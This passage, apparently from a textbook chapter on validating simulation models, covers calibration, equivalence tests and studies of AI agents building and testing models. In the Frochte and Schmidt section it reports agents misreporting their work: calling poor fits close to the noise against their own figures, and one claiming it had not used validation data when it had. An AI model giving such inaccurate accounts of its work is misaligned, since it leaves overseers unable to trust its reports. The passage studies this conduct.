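For a simple epidemic, the final-size equation used earlier to check the program gives the exact share of the town that has had the disease by the end. This share depends on the reproduction number, β/γ in the hospital model, which is the average number of people one case infects when everyone else is susceptible. The share is 58% for a reproduction number of 1.5, 80% for 2 and 89% for 2.5. A permanent 25% cut in contacts lowers the reproduction number from 2 to 1.5, so the share must fall from 80% to 58%, and a program that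 gives 70% is wrong even though it correctly shows a decrease.

### When the expectation is wrong

Now suppose the restriction lasts only 60 days. A tester may still expect fewer infections under the stricter policy. The table shows the share of the town infected by the end of the epidemic, assuming a reproduction number of 2 whenever there is no restriction.

| Reduction in contacts | Permanent, from day 0 | 60 days, from day 20 | 60 days, from day 40 |
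|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| A quarter | 58% | 66% | 67% |
| Half | 1% | 78% | 52% |

The stricter restriction leads to fewer infections if it is permanent or starts on day 40, but more if it starts on day 20. An automatic test that required stricter restrictions to always reduce infections would therefore report a fault in a correct program.

This happens because halving contacts leaves more people susceptible when the restriction ends. With contacts halved from day 20, each case infects about one other person, so the disease neither grows much nor disappears. When contacts return to normal on day 80, about 94% of the town is still susceptible and more than 300 people are infectious. Each case again infects almost two others, and a large epidemic follows. With the milder restriction, the disease spreads slowly throughout the 60 days. By day 80 only 48% are susceptible,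 so each case infects slightly less than one other person and the epidemic dies down. The peak number of infectious people is also lower, at about 6,500 instead of 12,600.

The stricter restriction may still be the better choice, because it gives the authority more time. That is valuable if a vaccine is on its way or the authority can extend the measure.

The tester can correct the faulty expectation. If both restrictions start on the same day, the total number of people infected so far must be lower under the stricter one on every day until they end. On day 80 the totals are 6% of the town under the stricter restriction and 52% under the looser one, so the program passes.

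Murphy and colleagues had a similar experience with their simulated emergency department. They expected that adding a nurse would not lengthen the average stay, but in one test with five patients and one doctor, the average rose from 217.4 to 220.2. With the second nurse, the fifth patient was ready for a procedure sooner. The doctor was free and started it at once, so the fourth patient, who was nearly ready to go home, had to wait. The program was following its scheduling rule correctly, so the researchers revised their expectation.

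Both cases were settled by tracing the result step by step until somebody could explain it. A team that deletes a failed test without doing this may lose the only evidence of a real fault. If the expectation changes, the team should record the explanation with the new one, as it would for any change to the acceptance criteria.

### Tests written by language models

Writing scenario tests takes time and knowledge of the system, and researchers have begun using language models for the first part of the work. *Using Large Language Models for Black-Box Testing of FMU-Based Simulations* (Mughees, Sudheerbabu and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of this on a simulation of the system that cools a ship engine's lubricating oil. An FMU (Functional Mock-up Unit) is a standard package for exchanging simulation models between companies. It often hides the equations, so the tester can only set inputs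 and observe outputs.

The language model, GPT-4.1, reads the specification and first writes test ideas without numbers, each in three parts called Given, When and Then. The researchers had used this format in an earlier method, *Validation of Dynamic Simulation Models using Metamorphic Testing and Given-When-Then Patterns*, and found it easy for engineers to use. One idea is roughly this: given normal conditions, when the engine load suddenly rises, then the oil temperature returns to its target. An expert discards ideas that don't make physical sense, and the language model adds numbers to the rest. Here, the load rises from 0.5 to 0.9 after 150 seconds, and the oil must be within one degree of 70 °C by 700 seconds and stay there. The expert checks the numbers, and ordinary software runs the test.

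In six trials without the expert, an average of only 47% of the scenarios were valid. With the expert, the figure was close to 100% because the expert removed or corrected the invalid ones. Comparing the filtered tests with tests an expert had written by hand was more useful. The researchers altered recorded outputs in 70 ways, for example by replacing part of a curve with random values. The filtered tests detected 47 of the alterations and the handwritten ones 48.

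On this one system, the language model and the expert together did as well as the expert alone. It is less clear whether using the language model saved any work, because although it needed less than a minute for a batch of tests, the study doesn't report how long the expert spent reviewing them.

Some of the same researchers then replaced the expert's review with further AI agents. In *Multi-Agent Specification-based Metamorphic Testing of FMU-Based Simulations* (Kulshreshtha, Mughees and colleagues, 2026), one agent proposed metamorphic relations for the same cooling system, a second corrected or rejected them, a third turned them into tests and a fourth checked the tests. All of them used GPT-5.4-mini, a small language model. Over ten sessions, they produced an average of 56 tests per session, in about 16 minutes.

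On average, 26% of these tests failed on the original simulation, which its designers had tested by hand and the researchers treated as correct. If the simulation is correct, all these failures are false alarms, about 14 per session. The failure rate ranged from 8% to 47% across sessions with the same settings. The tests that passed on the original detected 56% of the altered outputs.

The relations themselves seem to have been sound, because an expert later found them meaningful and consistent with the specification. Many of the false alarms came from details, such as an output that moved in the right direction but settled outside the tolerance the agents had chosen. An engineer would often know the right tolerance from experience with the real machine, and the specification may not contain it.

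Both studies altered the recorded curves without changing the simulation itself. A real fault in the equations usually affects several outputs at once and may leave each curve looking smooth and plausible, so the detection rates of 67% and 56% may not carry over to real faults. The false alarms are easier to interpret. Someone has to investigate each one, and after 13 harmless failures in a row, a team may check the next one less carefully.

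## Comparing the model with data

If records of the real system exist, the team can compare the model's output with them. The result is hard to interpret because a wrong model can match the records, as Barlas's three faulty epidemic models did, and a useful model's output can differ from them.

### Keeping some data for the test

Calibration means adjusting a model's parameters until its output matches observations. Enough adjusting can make even a wrong model fit, so the team must test the model against validation data that were not used in the fitting.

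How the team splits the data determines how hard the test is. If the team fits the contact rate β to the odd days of an outbreak and tests the model on the even days, the model will almost certainly pass, because each even day lies between two days the model already matches. Holding back a whole outbreak makes the test much harder. The hospital team keeps both earlier outbreaks for testing, so it has to estimate β from other data, such as the growth of cases in other towns.

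Sterman (1983), in *Appropriate Summary Statistics for Evaluating the Historical Fit of System Dynamics Models*, recommends taking parameters from interviews, engineering data, surveys and other detailed sources rather than from the totals that the model should reproduce. The whole historical record can then be used to test the model.

Validation data can no longer provide an independent test of a model once the team has used them to change it. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, criticise a common practice in hydrology. Modellers calibrate on the first part of a record and compare the model with the second part. The fit is usually poor, so they adjust the parameters again and then call the model verified. By then they have used the whole record for calibration and have none of it left for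 an independent test.

### Patterns as well as points

A point-by-point comparison measures the difference between model and data at each moment, which exaggerates small errors in timing. While an epidemic grows at 0.2 per day, a curve of hospital patients that is correct except for being five days late is 63% too low every day. The curve still gives the right number of beds, and its delay is within the seven days the authority accepts.

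Sterman therefore also asks whether the output has the same kinds of growth and cycles as the data, with similar relative sizes and timing. For a model of the business cycle, a modeller might compare the average length and height of the cycles. Sterman cites Forrester's result that, even with a perfect model, nobody can predict the exact course of a social system further ahead than a quarter of its natural cycle, because random disturbances change the timing.

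In *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models*, Frochte and Schmidt had AI agents build models of physical devices, including a real switching magnet. The magnet's measured curves have sharp edges, so an error of a tenth of a millisecond in a switching time produces a large difference between model and measurement at that moment. The researchers therefore judged the models on nine features rather than point by point. These included closing times, release times and peak speeds, each with a tolerance. Of 35 models, 14 had all nine features right, but only one would have passed a point-by-point test. The magnet's builder, who rated the models' charts without knowing these results, tended to give lower ratings to models that missed more features. The feature test was somewhat lenient, since it passed five of the seven models that the builder rated "not good".

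Plotting one output against another can also help locate a fault. Sargent and colleagues describe a model of a computer system whose plots differed from those of the real machine. The modellers had followed the machine's description, but found that the machine scheduled its jobs by a different rule from the one described.

### Splitting the error into three parts

A common measure of fit is the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between simulated and actual values. Sterman splits it into three parts with a formula from the econometrician Henri Theil:

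mean squared error = (S̄ − Ā)² + (s_S − s_A)² + 2(1 − r) s_S s_A

S̄ and Ā are the averages of the simulated and actual values, s_S and s_A are their standard deviations, and r is the correlation between them. The first part, bias, is large if the model is too high or too low on average. The second, unequal variance, is large if the model's ups and downs are too big or too small. The third, unequal covariance, is large if the ups and downs come at the wrong times.

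In this invented example, each of three hospital models has only one kind of error.

| | Patients in weeks 1 to 8 | Mean squared error | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 100, 100, 300, 500, 300, 100, 100, 100 | | |
| Model A | 200, 200, 400, 600, 400, 200, 200, 200 | 10,000 | Bias |
| Model B | 50, 50, 350, 650, 350, 50, 50, 50 | 5,000 | Variance |
| Model C | 100, 100, 100, 300, 500, 300, 100, 100 | 20,000 | Covariance |

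Model C is the best one for ordering beds despite having the largest error, because its peak is the right size and only a week late. If the authority used Model B, which has the smallest error, it would order 150 beds too many.

Sterman applied the formula to a model of energy and growth in the US economy, starting in 1950. The model's figures for private investment were off by 11.7%, but nearly 90% of the squared error was covariance. Actual investment had fluctuated around the simulated values with the business cycle, which was deliberately left out of the model. The model's energy prices were off by 14%, and 58% of that squared error was bias, because the model did not reproduce part of a long fall in prices before 1970. For energy consumption after conversion losses, nearly two thirds of the squared error was variance. The model assumed a constant efficiency of 80%, whereas actual efficiency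 fell from 88% to 70%.

Sterman considers all three errors acceptable in a model for comparing long-term policies. His judgment is easiest to support for investment, because the model's purpose excluded the business cycle from the start. For the other two, the formula shows the kind of error, but someone still has to judge whether it affects the policies.

### Why "no significant difference" proves little

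Many teams test whether the model and data differ significantly, and accept the model if they don't. A bad model can pass such a test when there are few data, so *Model validation using equivalence tests* (Robinson and Froese, 2004) proposes assuming that the model is unacceptable unless the data show otherwise.

An equivalence test checks whether a model's average error is small enough for its intended use. The team first sets a margin based on that use, say ±5%. It then tests whether the data rule out an average error of −5% or lower, and whether they rule out one of +5% or higher. The model passes only if they rule out both. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) gives a simpler way to do the same calculation. With each test at the 5% significance level, the model passes exactly when the 90% confidence interval for its average error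 lies inside the margin.

| 90% interval for the average error | Usual test | Equivalence test, ±5% |
|---|---|---|
| −8% to +9% | Passes: no significant difference | Fails |
| −1% to +3% | Passes: no significant difference | Passes |
| +1% to +3% | Fails: significant difference | Passes |

The first interval contains zero, so the usual test finds no difference. But it also contains −8% and +9%, so the error could be well outside the margin. In the third row, the usual test rejects a model that is clearly accurate enough, which happens often when data are plentiful.

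A good model can fail an equivalence test when there is too little data. The first interval is centred on +0.5%, so that model may be excellent, but the team needs more evidence. Narrowing the interval to the width of the second would take about 18 times as many observations.

The hospital team can't get that many. Suppose the model's peak was 2% too low for one earlier outbreak and 3% too high for the other. Both errors are well within the 10% limit, but with only two observations, the 90% interval for the average error runs from −15% to +16%. Daily records don't help, because a hospital with 500 patients today will have a similar number tomorrow, and the usual formulas require independent observations. Sargent and colleagues prefer statistical tests where the assumptions hold, but say that modellers most often compare graphs because the data are too few or unsuitable. The team can still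 check the model against its written criterion on both outbreaks, as long as the authority knows that this is limited evidence.

Errors can also cancel out in an average, for example if a model overestimates small outbreaks and underestimates large ones. *A regression-based equivalence test for model validation* (2005) extends the method to check individual predictions as well as the average.

### Different models that fit the same data

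Even if a model's equations are right, more than one set of starting values and parameters may fit the data. Suppose the authority tries to estimate h, the fraction of cases who need a bed, from the first three weeks of an epidemic. It knows the daily admissions but not how many people are infected. The model fits the admissions if it starts with 10 infectious people and h is 3%. It fits them just as well with 5 infectious people and an h of 6%, because half as many people are infected and each is twice as likely to need a bed. Over those three weeks, admissions in the two versions differ by less than 2%, but the first version gives a peak of 700 patients and the second a peak of 1,400.

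The data may also fit more than one mechanism. Frochte and Schmidt give the example of two machine parts that move as one, with friction acting on only one of them. The motion is the same whichever part has the friction, but an engineer who wants to redesign one of the parts needs to know which part that is.

### Models supplied by AI agents

In a study published in October 2026, Frochte and Schmidt treated AI agents like an engineering office that supplies models to a client. Each agent received a short description of a device, recorded measurements and the size of the measurement noise, and had to deliver a calibrated Modelica model. One device was a real magnet. The others were simulations with noise added, so the researchers knew the right answers. These simulated devices were a mass on a spring, a sled with friction, a small electric motor, and a drive train powered by a battery. The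 descriptions left out some of the physics. For example, the one for the mass on a spring didn't mention damping, so the agent had to discover it in the data.

The researchers checked each delivery in layers and recorded the results separately:

- Conformance: the model must run, and its physics must come from components in the Modelica library.
- Parameters: the fitted values must be close to the true ones.
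- Behaviour: on every fitting and validation experiment, the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) may be at most √2 times the noise. Noise and model error add as squares, so this allows a model error as large as the noise.
- Power balance: a motor must not create energy.
- Reading: the magnet's builder examined seven of the magnet models to see whether an engineer could adapt them to a new design.

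They also compared each agent's report with the file it delivered. A run on a simulated device counted as solved if it passed the conformance and behaviour checks. The table shows the 138 graded runs on these four devices.

| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| Solved | 80 |
| No usable model, or a breach of the library rule | 11 |
| File contained the starting values, not the fitted ones | 2 |
| Error above the threshold on the fitting data | 39 |
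| Passed on the fitting data, failed on the validation data | 6 |

These runs come from nine language models. Seven others are excluded because they never produced a simulation model that passed the behaviour check, so 80 of 138 overstates how well the sixteen did overall. The best two, Opus 5 and gpt-5.6-sol, solved all four tasks every time.

The validation data were needed to expose only six of the 58 failures. In 39 cases the model didn't fit even its calibration data, and the typical error was 3.6 times the noise. The agents could have noticed this by dividing the error by the noise. In 23 of these cases the agent reported the excess error or a weakness in the model but delivered the model anyway. In another 10 the agent described the fit as close to the noise, although the figures in its report contradicted this.

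These agents received the force or voltage applied to the device as a list of samples, and many wrongly joined the samples with straight lines, which turned sudden steps into ramps. Even a correct model then couldn't fit the data, so the calibration shifted the parameters to compensate. Eight runs by three language models estimated the mass about 1% too low for this reason. On the first two devices, 17 of the 22 runs that missed the threshold on their fitting data had joined the samples with straight lines, and none of the 38 solved runs had.

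The agents could see the validation data but were told not to fit their models to it. One report on the magnet stated that the agent had followed this instruction, although it had used the validation experiment to work out the coil's resistance. For the simulated devices, the researchers ran five further experiments that no agent had seen. Of the 80 solved models, 72 also passed these.

Passing the behaviour check did not show that a model had the right mechanism. Some of the accepted drive-train models had friction that grows with speed, as in the true system, and others had constant friction. After the start, the speed stayed within 15% of its average, so the two kinds of friction had almost the same effect. For the sled, the researchers raised the mass or the spring stiffness by half in both the device and the models. Only 6 of 19 models that had passed the behaviour check stayed within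 the threshold after this change.

### The motor that created energy

In the drive train, a battery feeds an electric motor that turns a load. The agents had measurements of the battery current and the output speed. One model matched all these measurements but broke the law of conservation of energy.

A turning motor generates a voltage that opposes the battery. This voltage is k times the speed, and the motor's torque is k times the current. The electrical power it converts is voltage times current, or k × speed × current. The mechanical power it delivers is torque times speed, which gives the same product because k is the same constant in both equations.

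Modelica's library has a component that contains both the voltage and torque equations, with a single constant k. The agent instead built the motor from separate blocks, gave each equation its own constant and fitted the two independently. The fitted voltage constant was 0.614 and the torque constant was 1.158. The mechanical power was therefore almost 1.9 times the electrical power, and over 20 seconds the motor took in 31.4 kJ and gave out 59.2 kJ.

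The measurements couldn't reveal this. When the current is steady, it equals the battery voltage minus the motor's opposing voltage, divided by the resistance. Suppose the battery supplies 240 volts, the motor generates 230 volts and the resistance is 0.5 ohms. The current is 10 / 0.5 = 20 amperes. Halving all three numbers gives 5 / 0.25, which is also 20 amperes. When the current is changing, it also depends on the inductance, but halving that too leaves the current the same. The torque depends on the current and the other constant, so the speed doesn't change either. In the agent's model, the battery voltage, resistance and inductance were all too low by a factor of about 1.87.

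The model passed the validation experiment and all five unseen ones despite its error, and more measurements of current and speed would not have exposed it. A voltmeter on the battery would have exposed the error, and the power balance did so without extra measurements.

The model did fail acceptance, but for a different reason. The agent had written its own equation for the battery, and with a library battery the model would have counted as solved. It was the only one of 68 motor models that created energy, but 64 of them used the library component, which rules this error out. The error may be more common where no such component exists.

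### Telling the agents the threshold

The original tasks gave the noise level but not the largest acceptable error. In a follow-up, Frochte and Schmidt repeated three combinations of language model and task that had often led to poor fits, this time stating that threshold. The agents solved the task in 13 of 24 runs, compared with none of nine control runs that used the original text. With the threshold alone, they solved it in 5 of 11 runs. When the researchers also told them to compare their errors with the threshold, repair their model and report any shortfall, they solved it in 8 of 13.

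In 23 of the 24 runs, the agents compared their errors with the threshold, and no report described an excessive error as close to the noise. But the agents solved the task only if they also found a better way to reconstruct the input. Sonnet 5, one of the two language models, succeeded in only one of eight runs on the sled with a stated threshold. The threshold improved the reports more reliably than it improved the agents' models. The follow-up was small, and the researchers had chosen cases where the agents usually failed, so the results don't show how much a stated threshold would help elsewhere.

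### Can data prove a model true?

Oreskes and colleagues argue that nobody can prove a model of a natural system true, however well it matches the data. (They use "verification" to mean establishing truth, not checking a program.) Suppose a researcher promises to stay at home if it rains. A friend who finds the researcher at home can't conclude that it is raining, since there may be another reason to stay in. Similarly, a correct model would match the data, but a match doesn't prove the model correct, because another model might match equally well or two errors might cancel.

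A mismatch between a model and data is also hard to interpret, because it shows that something is wrong but often not which assumption is at fault. Suppose a researcher promises to stay home if it rains, but it rains and the researcher is out because of a death in the family. The promise was sincere but didn't allow for everything that might happen. Models of natural systems are open in this sense, because they depend on incomplete data and on assumptions about everything they leave out.

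A model that matches past data well may still fail to predict the future, because conditions may change. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five studies that checked the predictions of earlier groundwater models against what later happened, and none of the models had predicted the future accurately. They conclude that data can support a model to some degree but never prove it, and that models are most useful for guiding research and challenging existing ideas.

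Many modellers accept this logic and still think validation is worthwhile. Sterman had already written in 1983 that nobody can establish a model's truth, and that testing builds confidence in a model for a particular purpose. Barlas and Carpenter (1987), in *A Fundamental Philosophy of Science Question and Validation of System Dynamics Models*, compare causal simulation models to scientific theories, which nobody can prove either. Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, observes that some authors call validation essential and others impossible. This disagreement is partly about what "validation" means, since validation in Sargent's sense doesn't require showing that a model is true.

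Oreskes and colleagues are not satisfied with "adequate for a purpose", because somebody has to decide what counts as adequate. A model may meet a regulator's standard for a nuclear waste site that is too weak. They also think words like "valid" encourage modellers to look for a positive result. These are good reasons to state the model's purpose and limits openly and to have someone other than the builder approve them. They are weaker reasons to give up on validation, since a health authority has to decide how many beds to provide in any case. Their argument is strongest where a model goes beyond its data. A good match with two past outbreaks is little help if the next disease spreads differently or people react to it differently.

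### Systems with little data

If there is only one real observation, the team can run the model many times and see where that observation falls among the results. Sargent and colleagues describe a hospital model for which the real average over 24 weeks lay within the range of the model's 24-week averages. This test can expose a model that is far off, but passing it is weak support for a model, because almost any observation will fall within the range if the model's output is very erratic.

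Data are especially scarce for models of how people behave. Some researchers now use language models to play the people in an agent-based model, for example as users of a social network. These agents are part of the simulation and don't build it. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed 35 such studies, collected in March 2025. Of these, 22 relied mainly on subjective assessment, and 15 of those 22 used nothing else. Often the assessment was of face validity, meaning whether the behaviour looks plausible to an observer. One coder classified all the studies, so the exact counts are less certain than the general picture.

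Face validity is weak evidence here because language models are good at producing plausible text. In some of the studies a language model did the judging, which is circular. In others, the researchers took it as a good sign that their simulated users formed echo chambers, as real users do. But the language models' training data probably included descriptions of echo chambers, and the models may just have reproduced them. Larooij and Törnberg also found tests that didn't fit the purpose of the model. If a simulation is supposed to show how a ranking algorithm affects what people share, checking that the posts sound human doesn't help much.

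The results can also depend on details that should make no difference. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had language models play a game in which each player repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate. They described the player's character in prose, as a list or as a table, with the same meaning each time. Changing the format shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points, while the same change shifted another language model's rate by only one point. A researcher who tries several formats and keeps the one that matches human data has calibrated the simulation, perhaps without realising it, and needs new data to test it.

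Experiments with real people provide better evidence, but the size of the effect matters. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026) points out that a simulation in which nobody reacts to the intervention can pass an equivalence test. Suppose a precise experiment found that warning labels reduce the sharing of false news by 2 percentage points, and the researchers accept an error of up to 5 points. A simulation in which the labels do nothing is off by 2 points, so it passes. To find out whether the simulated people react as real people do, the researchers would need an experiment with an effect clearly larger than the error they accept.

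## What each kind of check catches in AI-built models

The checks worth running depend on the mistakes the builder makes. In a November 2026 study, Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira recorded the mistakes AI agents made when building factory models. They measured how many of these mistakes a trial run and a set of behavioural checks caught, using comparison with a reference model as the standard.

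### A benchmark with known answers

The agents worked in SimuLean, a free factory simulator that the two researchers developed. It supplies tested components, such as machines, queues and vehicles, which an agent assembles through commands. The benchmark has 18 tasks, from a single machine to production lines with published data. In a typical task, four machines stand in a row with buffers of at most three parts between them, and the agent is given each machine's average processing time and has to find the throughput and how busy each machine is. The researchers set four tasks aside while designing the commands so that they couldn't tune the commands to those tasks.

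The researchers wrote a reference model for every task and fixed the acceptance criteria before the main runs. Throughput and utilisation (the share of time a machine or person is busy) had to be within 5% of the reference, and queue contents and waiting times within 15%. An equivalence test with these margins compared the models, using 100 runs of each. The test software ran the model the agent left and did not use the agent's own report.

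Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, made 243 attempts without human help, using several versions of the commands. They produced 207 valid models, typically in about two minutes each. Six attempts ended at a token limit, a cap on how much text an agent may process, and count as producing no model. The other 30 were silent errors, where the model built and ran but answered the question wrongly.

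Opus did worse on the four held-out tasks, producing valid models in 16 of 24 attempts, compared with 77 of 84 on the other tasks. But six of the eight failures on the held-out tasks came from a single task with a misleading text.

### The thirty silent errors

| Error | Models | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Operator counted as busy during a break | 15 | A check that nobody works at a stopped station |
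| Demand doubled twice | 9 | Asking which demand the request means |
| Wrong time unit | 3 | A rough hand calculation of the throughput |
| Invented priority rule | 2 | Comparing the model's rules with the request |
| Forklift handling modelled differently from the request | 1 | The same comparison |

The most common error occurred in a task with two stations and an operator who takes breaks. The agents stopped the stations during the break but not the operator. If a part was unfinished when the break began, the operator stayed assigned to it, and the simulator recorded the break as work. The operator's utilisation was recorded as 0.94 instead of 0.88, a difference of about half an hour in an eight-hour shift. Throughput and queue contents were correct, so a team that checked only those would have accepted the model. The error was partly due to SimuLean's design, which attached breaks to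 stations and had no calendar for operators.

In the task with the misleading text, the agents received an existing model and were told that "demand has doubled". The model already contained the doubled demand, but the agents doubled it again in all nine attempts. Whether this was their mistake is debatable, since Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira classify the text as ambiguous. A careful engineer would have asked for clarification. No agent asked a question in any of the 243 attempts, but nobody was there to answer one, so the study doesn't show whether agents would ask if someone could answer.

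Two of the three models with wrong time units treated minutes as hours, which made their throughput 60 times too low. Anyone who knows that a three-minute job allows at most 20 parts an hour would notice the error. The task was to find the best division of buffer space among the machines, and both models found the same one as the reference, but they could not be used to predict output.

In two other models, the agent added a rule about which jobs go first without being asked. Such a rule is often sensible in a real factory, and nothing in the model's output shows that it wasn't requested.

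### What the checks caught

The trial run, which the researchers call a build-and-run gate, builds the model, runs it briefly and rejects it if it produces an error, stalls or deadlocks (every part waits for another). The gate was active in 216 of the attempts and blocked none of them.

The researchers also wrote eight behavioural checks that need only the model. These test, for example, whether parts reach the exit, whether the number of parts balances, whether Little's law holds, and whether anyone works at a stopped station. The researchers then planted 45 defects in correct models, including wrong routes, time distributions, units and capacities, to see how the checks handle other faults.

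| Check | Silent errors caught (of 30) | False alarms (of 207 valid models) | Planted defects caught (of 45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build-and-run gate | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Eight behavioural checks | 16 | 21 | 11 |
| Comparison with a reference model | 30, by definition | 0, by definition | 32 |

The comparison with the reference determines which models count as valid, so its perfect score on the agents' models is guaranteed. Its result on the planted defects is more informative.

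The gate caught only defects that stop the model from running. All four defects it caught were missing connections in a closed line, where parts circulate and a missing connection eventually stops all movement. A model with the wrong machine capacity or processing time still runs, so the gate misses these errors. The agents had also been able to run and correct their models, so they had probably already fixed most defects that would stop a run.

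The results overstate how well the behavioural checks catch the agents' errors, because the researchers wrote the checks after seeing those errors. One check, that nobody works at a stopped station, found all 15 operator errors and raised no false alarms. The sixteenth error caught was a wrong time unit. The Little's law check flagged it by accident, through the short-run effect described earlier, which also caused most of the false alarms.

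None of the eight checks detected a doubled demand, an invented rule or a wrong time unit, because models with these errors are internally consistent. Someone has to compare the model with the request or with the real factory to find such an error.

The reference comparison missed 13 of the 45 planted defects. A defect can pass if it changes none of the measured outputs by more than the margin, as when someone halves the capacity of a buffer that never fills. Such a defect does no harm under the tested conditions, but it may cause a wrong answer if the factory becomes busier. All three kinds of check together still missed at least nine of the planted defects.

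### What a pass is worth

Excluding the six attempts that hit the token limit, 30 of the 237 models (13%) were invalid. The behavioural checks passed 200 models, of which 14 were invalid, so a pass reduced the chance that a model was invalid from 13% to 7%. The checks flagged the other 37, of which 16 (43%) were invalid. A flag is therefore a good reason to examine a model but not to discard it, since more than half of the flagged models were valid.

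These figures depend on how often the builder makes mistakes and on how well the checks suit those mistakes. If p is the share of invalid models before the check, d the share of invalid models it detects and f the share of valid models it wrongly flags, then:

invalid share after a pass = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f))

In the study p was 0.127, d was 0.53 and f was 0.10, which gives 7%. The table shows how the result changes under other assumptions.

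| Assumption | Invalid before the check | Invalid after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| As measured | 13% | 7% |
| Checks detect a third of invalid models | 13% | 10% |
| Agents never make the operator error | 7% | 7% |
| A weaker builder, with the measured detection rate | 40% | 26% |

The second row is probably closer to what a team can expect from checks written without knowing the errors in advance. The behavioural checks caught 11 of the 32 to 36 planted defects that the gate or the reference comparison rejected, or about a third.

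In the third row, the checks achieve nothing. Without the 15 operator errors, there would have been 222 models, 15 of them invalid, and the checks would have flagged only one of those 15, by accident, along with 21 valid models. It therefore helps to record each check's result separately. In this study, all 15 models flagged for work at a stopped station were invalid, but only one of the other 22 flagged models was.

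The checks are still worth having because they take almost no effort to run, and teams can add one whenever they discover a new kind of error. But a team that relies on them will probably find mainly the kinds of error it has seen before.

Adding a sentence to the request to define each output may prevent some errors. Opus also wrote six of the tasks as programs in SimPy, a Python library for discrete-event simulation, and all 18 attempts were valid. With SimuLean, 15 of 18 attempts at the same tasks were valid, and all three failures were the operator error. The SimPy instructions defined "busy" as "busy working on a part", which almost rules out counting a break as busy time. This definition may not fully explain the difference, because the agents also wrote the operator's behaviour themselves in SimPy.

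### Similar errors in other kinds of model

Silent errors were more common in a test with older language models. In *Can Large Language Models Implement Agent-Based Models?*, Fachada, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) gave 17 language models from 2025 or earlier a full description of an agent-based model in which predators hunt prey on a grid. Each language model had six attempts at implementing it in Python. The researchers first ran each program for five steps. They then ran each program that passed 30 times for 4,000 steps under each of two sets of parameters, and compared the results statistically with those of an established version of the model.

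Of the 35 programs that completed these runs, 15 gave results that differed significantly from those of the established version. Three of the 15 matched it under the first set of parameters and failed only under the second, which produces denser populations. With only the first set, the researchers would have accepted 23 programs, including these three. Of the 17 language models, GPT-4.1 succeeded in all six attempts, while most never succeeded.

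The predator-prey model in this test was designed for such comparisons, and its description was unusually complete. Ordinary descriptions leave more room for error. Some of the correct programs were also impractical. One took almost eight hours per run with the second set of parameters, while the established version took 20 seconds.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SimLLM*, tested two small open language models on 600 queueing tasks in SimPy. For one of them, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, 80% of the programs it wrote ran and printed results in the required format, but none followed the instructions. After extra training on queueing examples, 86% ran and 77% followed the instructions. Another language model judged whether programs followed the instructions, using strict rules. Those rules may partly explain why the score was exactly zero even for simple queues, so the size of the gap between the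 two rates is uncertain.

Two errors that recurred after training can pass the usual checks. In one, the program should move customers to a second station after they finish at the first, but it creates a new customer at the second station as soon as someone arrives at the first. If service times and the gaps between arrivals are exponentially distributed, the second station still receives customers at the right average rate and in the right random pattern, so the long-run average waiting time and utilisation at each station are correct. An extreme-condition test in which the first station never finishes serving anyone would expose the fault, because customers would still appear at the second.

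The second error is that the program restarts a job from the beginning when a breakdown interrupts it. If a job needs 10 minutes and the machine fails after 6, the job should need another 4 minutes after the repair, but the program runs the full 10 again. The output shows a slow system, which is what anyone would expect with breakdowns. A tester can find the error by setting the repair time to zero. Breakdowns should then have no effect on the results, but in this program they still lengthen every interrupted job.

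In *On Integrating Resilience and Human Oversight into LLM-Assisted Modeling Workflows*, Lekshmi P and Karanjkar (2026) had the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro build 35 factory models, each from a rough and a detailed description. They compared the results part by part with versions they had written by hand. None of the generated programs contained a syntax error, but some had extra machines, missing connections or subsystems merged into one long line.

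Many of these mistakes began with an ambiguous sentence. In one description, the output of the last group of machines went back to the first machine of an earlier group, but the language model connected it to both machines in that group. Another description listed separate processing times for three stages and later a single time for all machines. The language model reasonably used the separate times, but someone should have asked about the contradiction.

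Software can find a machine with no connections, but it can't tell when a properly connected machine shouldn't exist, so the researchers' system also draws a diagram of the layout for a person to check. The results suggest that this person should look closely at irregular connections, because smaller layouts with them had more errors than a line of 100 identical machines, which had almost none. Detailed descriptions generally reduced the total number of errors but led to more misplaced subsystems and more violations of the component library's rules, so the person should look for these when the description is detailed. The study used one language model, and the pattern may differ for others.

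Most of the available tests in system dynamics cover causal maps, which are diagrams of what influences what, rather than models that can be run. A plus sign on an arrow means that two variables move in the same direction, so "fewer nurses lead to fewer discharges" is a plus. *How Well Can AI Build SD Models?* (Schoenberg, Girard and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 language models on such maps, and the best scored 92.9%. GPT-4o found every link but had trouble with plus signs when the text described a decrease.

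A wrong sign can reverse a model's behaviour. A feedback loop amplifies change if it has an even number of minus signs and counteracts change if the number is odd. In the hospital model, more infectious people cause more new infections, which add to the number of infectious people. Both links have plus signs, so the epidemic grows. If one is wrongly marked minus, the loop holds infections down. Anyone who runs the model will notice the error, but a map can't be run, so a person has to check its signs.

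In *Toward Automating System Dynamics Modeling*, Botello, Llinas and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to identify the feedback structure behind three short stories. In one, growth slows as it runs into a limit. GPT-4o usually mistook this for a related pattern in which growth falters because investment is too low. A manager with the wrong diagnosis might pay for new capacity when the real limit is something else. GPT-4o recognised the pattern once the prompt included definitions of the possible structures. It also tended to add variables and links that weren't in the textbook solutions, though some additions may be legitimate, since two modellers can describe the same system with different variables.

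These studies used different language models and defined errors differently, so their error rates are not comparable. But many of the errors they describe are conceptual mistakes the language model made about the system being simulated.

### The welding workshop

Comparison with a reference model was the most effective check in the SimuLean study, but teams working on real projects rarely have a reference model. They can build the model a second time instead. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira did this for a workshop that welds joints for the steel foundations of offshore wind turbines, and found an error in a model that experts had built and published.

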